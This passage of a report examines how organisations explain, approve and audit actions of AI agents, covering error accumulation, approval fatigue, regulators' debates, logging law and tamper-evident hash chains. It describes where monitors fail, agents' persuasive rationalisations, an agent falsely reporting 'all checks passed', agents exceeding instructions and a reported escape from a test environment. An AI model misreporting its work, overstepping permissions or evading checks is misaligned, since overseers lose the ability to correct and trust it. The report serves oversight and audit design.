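Recovery is harder to judge because a change of plan can look like a correction. In 34 of their failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that the agent responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the mistaken state. Typically the agent chose a different next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often recovery works. Still, the results suggest asking for evidence that the agent dropped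 the false belief and repaired any external effects. That evidence should come from rechecking the database or another outside source, since *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that self-correction without external feedback is unreliable.

The software around the agents can itself produce a false final report. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one system and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed 25 of them. The software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. An account of why a run stopped must therefore distinguish an agent's decision from a crash, a time limit or a person's intervention.

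### Explaining omissions and delays

An omission can be a cause in the same sense as an action. In a formal example in *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic* (2012), a robot waits before trying to pick up an object, and its waiting counts as an actual cause of its not carrying the object later. But causation alone identifies too many omissions. The supplier would have its money if the agent had made the phone call, but also if it had held the invoice for a week or emailed the finance manager. The missing call stands out only because the call-back rule required it, so a specification has to state which actions are due and when.

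Sometimes an agent is right to do nothing, but it still has to justify that decision. Lin and colleagues call this standard "investigated non-action", which means the agent completes the checks that show why it should not act, and then stops. An agent that refuses at once may reach the right outcome without a reason for it. The best of the ten combinations of model and software they tested met this standard in 72.6% of cases.

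Waiting is harder to assess because several causes look the same to the person affected. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) distinguishes permitted steps that an agent left undone from steps that a control wrongly blocked. An agent may also be waiting for a person who does not know they are supposed to act. In a survey reported in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), one developer described workflows that got stuck waiting for human approval because the software failed to trigger the next step.

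To justify waiting, an agent must name the event it is waiting for, give a reason to expect it and set a date after which it will try something else. The agent that wrote to the wrong colleague had no reason to expect an answer from Alex Turner, yet it reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for one. In *OptionWorld*, an agent whose request came back for correction guessed that another record was missing and saved an instruction to retry once that record arrived. The rejection had never required such a record, and on day 24 the agent was still not retrying. The loan agent named its event, a reply to its email within fourteen days, but had no plan to telephone if none came.

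### How justified steps add up to an unjustified run

The supplier payment passes Lin and colleagues' test if R(a) covers only the order, the limit and the match with the register, but fails if R(a) also requires someone to have verified the register entry. A step can therefore be justified relative to a state that is based on a mistake. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern in a small model's written reasoning, where errors often emerged early and grew through "locally coherent steps".

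A run can also break a limit even when every step stays within it. Suppose an agent may pay up to 50,000 euros without approval and settles a 120,000-euro invoice in three payments of 40,000. Each payment is within the limit, but the total exceeds it. A specification therefore needs conditions on the whole run, such as limits on total spending or on the number of people whose data the agent may read.

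An agent may make a mistake well before it shows. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on 2025 models in *Failure as a Process*. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Typically, the agent reached the point from which it never recovered around step 12, and visible evidence of failure appeared only around step 16. An explanation that starts from the first visible symptom would begin about nine steps too late.

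### Error accumulation

Simple arithmetic shows why long runs need this attention. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of error, independently of the others. The chance that 40 steps contain at least one error is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps a run can have before its chance of success falls to s. If each step has accuracy p and any error makes the run fail, the answer is ln(s)/ln(p). Small gains in accuracy therefore allow much longer runs. For an even chance of success, a run can have about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%.

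Real errors, however, are not independent, partly because later steps use earlier results. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), success fell fastest with length on a task where one misapplied edit invalidated everything after it. Models can also imitate their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's history and found that it then made more errors, even on a task it could do almost perfectly at the first step. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect, so it matters less for current agents than for those of 2025.

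Errors also cluster in particular tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by the evaluator METR. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs at a task, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

It is less clear whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a run. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that the risk is constant for each minute a human would need to do the work. In 2026 he concluded that it probably declines during a task. Zhao proves that the usual graphs of success against task length cannot distinguish a falling risk from a mixture of easy and hard tasks that each have a constant risk, because both produce the same curve. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models and found that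 accuracy on the same opening steps dropped each time the task was twice as long. A step that an agent performs reliably in a short test may therefore be less reliable in a long run.

The same 1% error rate per step affects fewer runs when errors cluster. Suppose one run in ten has an error rate of 10% per step and the others have none. The average is still 1%, but only about 10% of 40-step runs contain an error, and those runs contain about four each on average. A reviewer who finds one mistake should therefore look for its source and then for other steps that relied on it. Spot checks of random steps would represent such runs poorly.

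### Faults in the surrounding software

Some errors come from outside the model. Shah and colleagues analysed 385 faults reported in 40 open-source agent projects and sorted them into 34 types under four headings.

| Part of the system | Faults counted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | The agent fails to stop |
| Context and memory | 67 | Stored records carry inconsistent times |
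| Tools and integration | 62 | A tool receives arguments it does not support |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | The system hides an error from a failed deletion |

The published counts add up to 370, slightly less than the full sample. They measure what developers reported and fixed, not how often deployed agents fail. But they show that the explanation for an agent's action can be that the model reasoned sensibly about bad input. For instance, if the company's memory software had saved the call-back note with the wrong date, even a careful agent might have accepted it.

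Most of the 145 developers surveyed thought the taxonomy matched their experience, but some said it left out faults that cause no crash, including plausible but logically wrong output, misunderstandings between agents and stalled approvals. Error logs are unlikely to reveal these faults, so detecting them depends most on someone having specified what the agent should justify.

### Patterns across many runs

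Some unjustified conduct can be seen only by comparing many runs. Suppose the lender's agent asks for extra proof of address more often when applicants live in rented rooms. Each request may have a sound reason, such as a name missing from a utility bill. Over a year, though, these applicants might typically wait nine days for an answer while homeowners wait four. An applicant given a full explanation of her own case would learn why the agent wanted the document, but not that applicants in rented rooms usually wait longer.

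Raza and colleagues propose giving affected people reports on whole populations, and triggering human review when the measured gap between groups exceeds a set tolerance. To do this, the lender has to record waiting times, document requests and outcomes in the same form for every run. It also has to compare similar applications and know who belongs to which group, which may mean holding sensitive data.

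Small gaps take many cases to detect. If waiting times typically vary by about five days around their average, then by a standard calculation an organisation needs roughly 400 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-day difference. A large bank would have these within weeks, but a small clinic might never have enough. An organisation that finds a clear gap has to justify the pattern as well as the individual cases. The gap alone does not show that the agent treated anyone unfairly, since the groups may differ in relevant ways.

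### How much explanation each step needs

Organisations have reason to ask an agent for more justification than they ask of a human professional, though not for every step. An accounts clerk does not write down why she opened an invoice, and a company that demanded such notes from an agent would collect thousands of sentences that nobody reads. But organisations can ask less of a clerk partly because she is trained, could lose her job, and can be questioned afterwards. If someone questions an agent later, the model writes a new answer from whatever the record contains. An agent can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices.

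Professionals have to give reasons at certain points, such as when they prescribe a drug or approve a large payment. It seems sensible to hold agents to the same standard, which is less demanding than it might appear. In the run with the renamed account, only two of the 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

The depth of explanation can then depend on how severe the possible harm is, how easily someone can undo it and whom it affects. One workable scale has four grades.

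| Grade | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No outside effect | Reading the invoice queue | An entry in the run record |
| Minor and easy to undo, inside the organisation | Moving an invoice to another queue | One sentence of reasons and a link to the evidence |
| Costly, hard to undo or affecting an outsider | Paying a supplier | The rule, the dated evidence, the alternatives ruled out and any approval |
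| Severe and irreversible harm to a person | Sending a seriously ill patient home | The same, with an independent check of the evidence |

The worst of the three factors should set the grade. A 200-euro error is minor for a large supplier but may be severe for someone who needs the money for rent. Reversibility also depends on what happens next. The company can restore old bank details in seconds, but it may not be able to recover a payment sent to the new ones, so changing the details gets the same grade as the payment. Whether a person must approve such actions beforehand is a separate question of timing.

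Grading each step by its own effects would still miss the fault in the supplier run, because reading a stored note changes nothing. A step should therefore get the same grade as any later action that relies on it. When the agent reads the note, it cannot know whether a later action will rely on it, so the system has to record every step in full and grade it only once an action depends on it. Omissions also need grades, based on what the missing action would have prevented, so the phone call that nobody made should get the same grade as the payment.

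## When to explain: before an action, during the run or after it

Once an organisation has decided how much explanation each action needs, it has to decide when to show that explanation to readers, who have very different amounts of time. Before a consequential action, an explanation helps someone decide whether to approve it. During a run, it helps someone decide whether to step in. Afterwards, it lets the affected person appeal, the organisation correct mistakes and auditors check the run.

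| Moment | Time the reader has | What the explanation must contain | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | A minute or two, while the run waits | The exact change, the rule, the dated evidence for and against, what happens next and whether anyone can undo it | Cover evidence the agent has yet to find, or actions for which it never asks |
| During the run | Seconds or minutes | The current action, any departure from the plan, running totals, and what a stop would leave half done | Undo earlier steps |
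| After the run | Days or weeks for an appeal, often months for an audit | The course of the run, the rules and evidence at the time, the effect on the person and how to correct it | Prevent the harm, or recover evidence that nobody kept |

In the supplier run, only seconds might pass between the change of bank details at step 7 and the payment at step 8, so a clerk could stop the payment only if an alert reached her immediately. If she halted the run after step 7, the 48,000 euros would be safe, but the register would still contain the new account and the next payment to that supplier would go there. She therefore also needs to know which changes to reverse.

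The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes "kill switches" that range from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover to human operation in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The Bank of England is exploring such switches for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

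An explanation written after the run has to separate the information the agent had when it paid from what people learned later, such as whether the email was genuine.

### An approval request for step 7

Suppose the company requires a finance manager to approve changes of bank details. A bad request might read:

> Update supplier record for Halden Packaging?
>
> The supplier has sent new bank details. Call-back done. The invoice for 48,000 euros is overdue and matches a purchase order.
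>
> Approve / Reject

Nothing in this request is strictly false, and most managers would probably approve it. A good request for the same action might read:

> Replace the bank account of Halden Packaging in the supplier register?
>
> Account in the register: ends in 4417, entered on 9 March.
>
> New account: ends in 8092, from an email received on 2 November. Nobody has verified the sender.
>
> Rule: changes above 10,000 euros need a call-back to a known number.
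>
> Call-back on file: one note, "call-back done", dated 9 March. It is older than the email.
>
> If you approve: the agent will next pay 48,000 euros into the new account. The bank may be unable to recover it.
>
> Other options: phone the supplier on the number in the register, or hold the invoice.
>
> Approve / Reject / Hold for call-back

The manager can now see that the email conflicts with the register and that a call in March cannot have confirmed a change requested in November. The call probably confirmed the account that the agent would replace.

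The agent should not write this request itself, because it had already accepted the note and would probably repeat the mistake. The surrounding software can fill in the accounts, dates and rule from the run record. Anthropic took a similar precaution when it built an automatic check on the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checking model does not see the agent's own prose, because the agent could produce persuasive rationalisations for a dangerous action.

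*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had set the software to approve actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A better prompt may still fail to prevent mistakes, since clinicians have followed wrong AI advice that came with an explanation.

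### How many reviewers approval needs

A company that runs 2,000 cases a day, with five consequential actions in each, has 10,000 actions to review. At two minutes per review, that takes

2,000 × 5 × 2 = 20,000 minutes ≈ 333 hours,

or about 42 people reviewing for eight hours without a break. If they can manage only six hours of careful reading a day, the company needs about 56.

Two minutes is enough time to read the good request above, but not to phone a supplier. Each of the 42 reviewers would also handle about 240 requests a day, nearly all presumably harmless. Whether reviewers can stay attentive under those conditions matters at least as much as the cost.

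### Whether people read what they approve

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each request would reach the fiftieth in under two hours.

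Anthropic was promoting its automatic check as an alternative to manual approval. The testers were also not protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. But low stakes are a weaker explanation for the drop during a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. New users also let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on Anthropic's usage data. The underlying study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), attributes the increase to gradually growing trust, but adds that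 some users may be changing a default they never wanted. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. More of them intervened during the work (69.2%) than checked the result afterwards (52.3%). One interviewee said that approving something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

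The evidence so far concerns programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. That is far better than the 13.6% cited earlier, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Yan's participants saw few requests, each stating in plain language the recipient, data or amount involved. The result is consistent with the idea that short queues and clearly stated effects help, but the study did not test that idea.

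### Reviewing fewer actions

Most organisations will not hire 42 reviewers, so they have to cut or replace some of the reviews. The table gives rough figures for the same 2,000 runs. The shares, batch sizes and longer review times are illustrative.

| Choice | Human work per day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every consequential action | 10,000 reviews of 2 minutes | 42 |
| Approve only the riskiest 5% | 500 reviews of 2 minutes | 2 |
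| Approve one plan per run | 2,000 reviews of 2 minutes | 8 |
| Approve similar actions in batches of 20 | 500 batches of 10 minutes | 10 |
| Examine 5% of runs afterwards | 100 runs of 10 minutes | 2 |
| Let automatic rules decide | Only the cases the rules send to a person | Depends on the rules |

Of the checks that come before an action, approval by risk class saves the most work, but it depends on putting each action in the right class. A company that classes payments as risky and edits to records as routine would let step 7 through without approval. Software that classifies whole tools has a similar weakness, because the same tool may correct a supplier's telephone number and replace its bank account. Yan had a language model classify tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, then simulated a ban on each category of action. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should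 have stopped and blocked 4% that they should have allowed.

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans and 3% of the requests. Some users presumably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate does not show that people are good at finding dangers in plans. The larger problem is that users review a plan before the agent has gathered the evidence. In the supplier run, the plan would have been to check and pay the overdue invoices, and the email with new bank details appeared only at step 3. The agent would have to ask again whenever the run departed from the plan. If the plan included "update supplier records as needed", the agent could change the bank details without departing from it, and so without asking again.

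Batching can make an odd case easier to spot. In a list of twenty changes to suppliers' bank details, a call-back date eight months before the request would stand out. But a reviewer can also approve the whole list after checking only the first few entries, and every supplier has to wait until the list is ready.

Sampling runs afterwards avoids those delays, but it comes too late to help the cases it finds. Suppose one run in a thousand contains a serious fault, which means two a day. A random 5% sample would on average find one such run every ten days and miss about nineteen others. Sampling is therefore useful for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, but it does little to protect any particular supplier.

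An automatic rule could have stopped the supplier payment without involving the finance manager. The software would refuse any change of bank details unless a call-back record, dated after the request, listed the new account. A company with enough data to produce the good approval request usually has enough to apply this rule, so the manager can spend time only on cases the rule cannot settle. The rule would fail if the agent could write the call-back record itself, or if fraudsters found a way around the rule that nobody had foreseen.

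Letting users write their own rules can also leave them deciding on actions one at a time. One group in Yan's study set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who had to approve each action. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Setting the rules may have made participants less suspicious of later requests, but the experiment cannot establish this, and some may have been happy with the extra actions.

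Where nobody can write an exact rule, a second model can judge each action. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people, and its performance did not decline during a session. In an earlier evaluation on 10,000 real tool calls, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, the company above would have 40 mistaken blocks a day, which one person could review in 80 minutes. However, rates from coding may not apply to payments.

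The check also missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the checking model identified the danger but accepted a sign of consent that did not cover the action. The supplier agent made much the same mistake with its call-back note. This check would not have had access to the note's date either, because Anthropic also withholds tool results from it to protect it from hidden instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

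### The dispute among financial regulators

Financial regulators disagreed in 2026 about how far to rely on human review. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had questioned "human-in-the-loop" review, in which a person approves every decision the AI makes, and had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

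The FSB's June consultation report was compatible with both views. It defined meaningful oversight as requiring people with the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and suggested investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations. For highly autonomous systems, it described a "human-in-command" who sets limits and manages the overall impact. It also listed human or dual approval for transactions above a certain value. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interpreted the main message as being that reviewing decisions one by one does not scale, so other AI systems would have to do more of the monitoring.

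The FSB's final guidance in October put more weight on human review. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB called for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses, with clear triggers for approval. It also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" because they do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Reuters links policymakers' concern to a series of incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

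The case for human review is strongest for irreversible actions. Accountability after a fraudulent payment may determine who bears the loss, but only a check beforehand can prevent it. A person may also notice that an agent has misread its goal in a way that no rule anticipated. Sceptics can reply that approval from a reviewer who has stopped reading gives false assurance and may lead a bank to neglect better controls. A second reviewer might not help much. If two reviewers each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, together they would catch only about 25%. Each might also read less carefully because the other was checking.

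Both positions are compatible with people reviewing a few important decisions. The Asian Banker describes a case from the FSB's consultation in which a bank's systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. The bank's agent proposes new detection rules, and the fraud team approves each rule before it takes effect. The team never has to examine individual signals, yet each approval affects a great many transactions. The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% from a year earlier, although this does not show how much the human approvals contributed.

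It is still unknown how many errors trained financial staff catch when they have good approval requests and short queues. Neither the coding test nor Yan's simulation resolves this. A bank could measure it by occasionally giving its own reviewers a faulty request that cannot execute and counting how many reject it.

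## What to record so that a run can be audited

The good approval request for step 7 depended on one detail, the date of the call-back note. An organisation has to decide before the first run which details to save, because it can rarely recover them later if it didn't.

The surrounding software should write the run record, and the agent should be unable to edit it. Otherwise the record is just another report from the agent, like "all checks passed".

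### The fields of a run record

| Field | What to save | In the supplier run |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and goal | The exact words, who gave them and when, any later changes | "Clear the overdue invoices", from the clerk |
| Versions | The model and its settings, the prompt, the tools, the policies in force | The call-back rule as it stood in November |
| Identity and authority | The agent's permanent identifier, who delegated the task, the limits they set | The agent's payment limit and its right to edit the register |
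| Tool calls | Full inputs and outputs, times, success or failure | The old account at step 4, the new one at step 7 |
| Evidence retrieved | The content, source, date and whether anyone verified it | The email of 2 November, from an unverified sender |
| Memory read and written | The text, its author, date and subject, the run it came from | The note of 9 March, about the account ending in 4417 |
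| Policy checks | The rule, the data it used, the result | No check of the call-back rule before step 7 |
| Approvals and refusals | The request as the reviewer saw it, the reviewer, the answer, the time | None |
| Errors | Messages, retries, time limits, what stopped the run | None |
| Final state | Values read from outside systems after the run, next to the agent's report | The new account in the register, the payment, "all checks passed" |

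An auditor would find the fault by comparing the date and subject of the note with the date of the email. The missing policy check would confirm it. The other fields look normal because the agent hit no errors, stayed within its payment limit and cleared the invoice. A company that logged only those fields would have no record of the fault.

An empty field can also mislead an auditor. "Approvals: none" could mean that no rule required an approval or that the software failed to save one. If no approval was required, the software should write "none required" and name the rule it applied.

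Vineis and colleagues separate what an agent sends to a tool from what the tool returns, so that readers can tell the agent's own statements from outside information. Memory blurs this distinction. If the agent writes "call-back done" in March and retrieves the note in November, its own claim looks like outside evidence. The record therefore needs to show who wrote each memory entry.

The log needs permanent identifiers because names can change. After the agent described earlier renamed its account "Alex Turner", a log that stored only display names would have shown its next messages as his. The log also needs the policy in force at the time, because policies change too. If the company raised the call-back threshold to 50,000 euros in December, an auditor who read only the current policy would conclude that the 48,000-euro case never needed a call.

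An organisational chart is weak evidence of human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* calls instead for a record of the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers their intervention and how they escalate a problem. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are not enough for high-risk work that people share with AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. The supplier run supports this, since its log could contain every tool call and still not show whose job it was to phone the supplier.

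### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring by the provider after sale, and to monitoring by the deployer. The article specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, where the requirements include the start and end of each use. A lender can therefore tell from Article 12 that its credit agent needs logs, but not whether they must include the date of a stored note.

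Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* page show that each duty covers only the logs that the provider or deployer controls. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, with the other postponed rules for high-risk systems. They would not cover the supplier run even then, because paying invoices is not a high-risk use.

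The words "under their control" matter because several companies may each hold part of an agent's record. The lender may hold the database queries, a software vendor the prompts and a model developer the reasoning text. The model developer may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the credit system. Article 25, in the wording the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider can use that agreement to secure access to logs it does not hold.

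The July amendments also let the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order companies it supervises to keep any data it considers necessary to check compliance. The office mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions including some systems from financial institutions.

### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards, mainly ISO/IEC 24970 on logging by AI systems, should eventually supply some of the detail that the Act omits. The draft *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), published by the European standards committee CEN, describes a typical log entry as having a timestamp, a source, an event-type code, content and a severity level. It requires technical documentation to justify the criteria for logging an event and to specify what happens when the log's memory is full.

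The draft makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. This could work badly for agents if designers judge each event by its immediate effect, because they would probably leave out the reading of the stored note. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, which is another reason to log every step.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a companion European standard, ties logging more closely to the AI Act. It counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so the software could log the missing phone call, provided somebody has set it up to check for the call. The draft also requires logs to be kept longer where harm is irreversible, until people can identify the harm and attribute it.

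However, its definition of traceability is narrower than auditability. It covers whether a provider or authority can reconstruct enough to verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The supplier agent could meet both conditions and still skip the call-back. The definition also does not mention the affected person.

In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the ISO standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, already gives the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the German edition as planned. Smith explains that the European standard is the one meant to create a presumption of conformity, under which authorities presume that a company following the standard has met the matching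 legal requirement. CEN plans to publish it in May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties start.

### The FINOS control

Financial companies can already use a more specific guide, *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry. It sets out four tiers of logging.

| Tier | Intended use | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low-stakes work under human oversight | Basic security events, and a written reason for keeping so little |
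| 1 | Moderate stakes, development and testing | Prompts, data sources, tool calls, times and outcomes |
| 2 | Customer-facing or regulated decisions | Tier 1, plus reasons that the model writes before each tool call |
| 3 | High-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems | Tiers 1 and 2, plus the full context and protection against tampering |

Tier 1 is meant for reconstructing what happened, not explaining why. It could still be enough to expose the fault in the supplier run if the saved data included the note's date and subject. A Tier 2 log without those details might contain only a fluent statement that the call-back was complete. If the budget can't cover both, good data about the evidence should probably take priority over more reasoning text.

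FINOS, an industry group, considers that Tier 3 satisfies the basic duty in Article 12 and that Tiers 0 and 1 fall short for high-risk systems. The article itself does not mention reasoning. Tiers 2 and 3 also call for confidence scores and rejected alternatives where feasible. If the model writes these, the log should label them as the model's statements, since nobody has checked them.

### Making later changes visible

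An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the log since the run. FINOS distinguishes tamper resistance, which makes records hard to alter, from tamper evidence, which lets an outsider detect an alteration. A hash chain is one way to provide tamper evidence.

A hash function H turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a completely different value, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each log entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

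h_t = H(h_(t−1) ‖ e_t)

Here e_t is the entry at position t, and ‖ joins two texts end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value h₀. The example below uses invented four-character hashes, while SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes of 64 characters.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone edits the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| e₁: read note "call-back done", dated 9 March | h₁ = 7c1e | d05b |
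| e₂: changed the account in the register to 8092 | h₂ = b40a | 38f7 |
| e₃: paid 48,000 euros to 8092 | h₃ = 19d3 | a62c |

Suppose an employee later changes "9 March" to "3 November", so that the call seems to have followed the email. The first entry now hashes to d05b, which does not match the stored 7c1e. If he replaces the stored hash as well, the second entry's hash no longer matches, because it depends on the first hash. To hide the change, he has to recompute every later hash, which changes the last one from 19d3 to a62c.

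Someone who controls the whole log can do this in a moment, so the chain helps only if an outsider already holds the original 19d3. The company could send its latest hash to its auditor every hour, or publish it in a log that allows additions but no deletions, which is one of the methods FINOS suggests. Any edit made before the hash leaves the company would still go unnoticed.

A hash chain does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the memory software had stamped the March note with a November date, or recorded a false "all checks passed", the chain would protect the false entry. It also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. To test whether the entries are true, an auditor has to compare them with records the company does not control, such as the bank's payment data or the telephone company's list of calls.

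### Why a rerun may differ

It might seem that an auditor could simply run the agent again and watch. But the agent samples its actions, so it may take a different path. Suppose it would repeat its original choice with a probability of 95% at each step. The chance that a rerun follows the same path for all nine steps is

0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63,

and for a 40-step run it is only about 0.13. Some vendors let customers turn off random sampling. Outputs can still vary slightly, because rounding errors may depend on how the vendor's servers group requests. The vendor may also have updated or retired the model.

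Changes in live data can be even more misleading. If the auditor reran the supplier task the next day, the agent would find the new account in the register at step 4, because the first run put it there. The register would then match the email, and the rerun would show no sign of a conflict. With live tools, the agent might also make a second payment.

Stored tool outputs solve part of this problem. Replay software can intercept each tool call and return the saved result, so the agent again sees the old account at step 4. This works as long as the agent makes the same calls. If it searches for a telephone log that it never opened in the original run, there is no saved result, and the auditor must stop the replay or invent a plausible one.

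Even a perfect replay shows only what the agent can do under those conditions. The stored outputs are better evidence of what it did in the original run, and an auditor can read them without running the agent.

### Storage and retention

Storage is rarely a good reason for leaving fields out. If each run takes 1 MB and the company handles 2,000 runs a day, keeping the records for 180 days takes

1 MB × 2,000 × 180 = 360,000 MB = 360 GB,

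which fits on an ordinary laptop. Even at ten cents per gigabyte a month, the bill would be 36 dollars. Large scans and images would add to this.

Careless logging can multiply the figure. At each step, the model receives the whole text of the run so far. Suppose a run has 40 steps and each adds 25 KB, which makes 1 MB in total. Software that saves the model's full input at every step stores

25 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 20,500 KB,

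or about 20 MB per run and more than 7 TB over the 180 days. Saving each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards avoids the repetition.

A 180-day deletion timer is too short for a company subject to the AI Act's six-month minimum, because six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days. Even six months may be far too short. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, more than five years passed between the Austrian court's ruling and the EU Court of Justice's judgment. An organisation should at least suspend deletion as soon as somebody disputes a run, though this does not help people who learn of the problem after the records have been deleted.

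An agent's memory can outlast the records of where it came from. The supplier agent's note dated from March, and the agent used it in November. If the company deleted run records after six months, the record of the March run would have disappeared in September, and the auditor could no longer find out who had phoned the supplier or which account they had confirmed. The company should keep the record behind a memory entry for as long as the agent can use that entry, and then for the retention period of the last run that relied on it. The simplest alternative is to delete old memories on the same schedule as the records.

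### Personal data and trade secrets

The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. The six-month minimum for keeping logs in Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise, so organisations cannot rely on it to justify storing everything for that long.

In the loan case, the record contains a court judgment against a stranger with the applicant's name. If the lender deletes the judgment, the applicant may be unable to prove the mistake, but keeping it means holding details of a debt owed by someone who never applied for a loan. One compromise is to keep only the details that show the mismatch, such as the stranger's date of birth and the case number, and to restrict who can read them. Removing names from the log, which the ISO draft lists as a possible logging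 process, works for statistics about many runs but works badly here because the question is whose debt it was.

Saving a link instead of a copy keeps less personal data in the record, but the linked page may change. For example, a link to the supplier's entry in the register would show the new account after step 7. The record needs at least the old value, or a link to a version that the company will not overwrite.

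Deleting an entry would also break every later link in the hash chain. The company can avoid this by storing personal data separately and putting only its hash in the chain. It should add a long random number to the data before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise recover a date of birth by hashing every possible date. Once the company deletes the data and the random number, the remaining hash reveals practically nothing, and auditors can still check the other entries.

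Hashes can also help protect trade secrets. A company that considers its agent's prompt confidential can give its auditor a hash of the prompt on the day the agent starts using it. If a court later asks for the prompt, the company can prove that it has handed over the version that was hashed, without having shown it to anyone earlier. The software should remove passwords and access keys from a tool call before saving it.

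For some low-stakes work, the risk of a leak may outweigh the value of a detailed record. FINOS allows for this in Tier 0, which replaces the audit trail with human oversight. Tier 0 would be a poor choice for an agent that can change bank details, especially because people often approve requests without noticing a problem.

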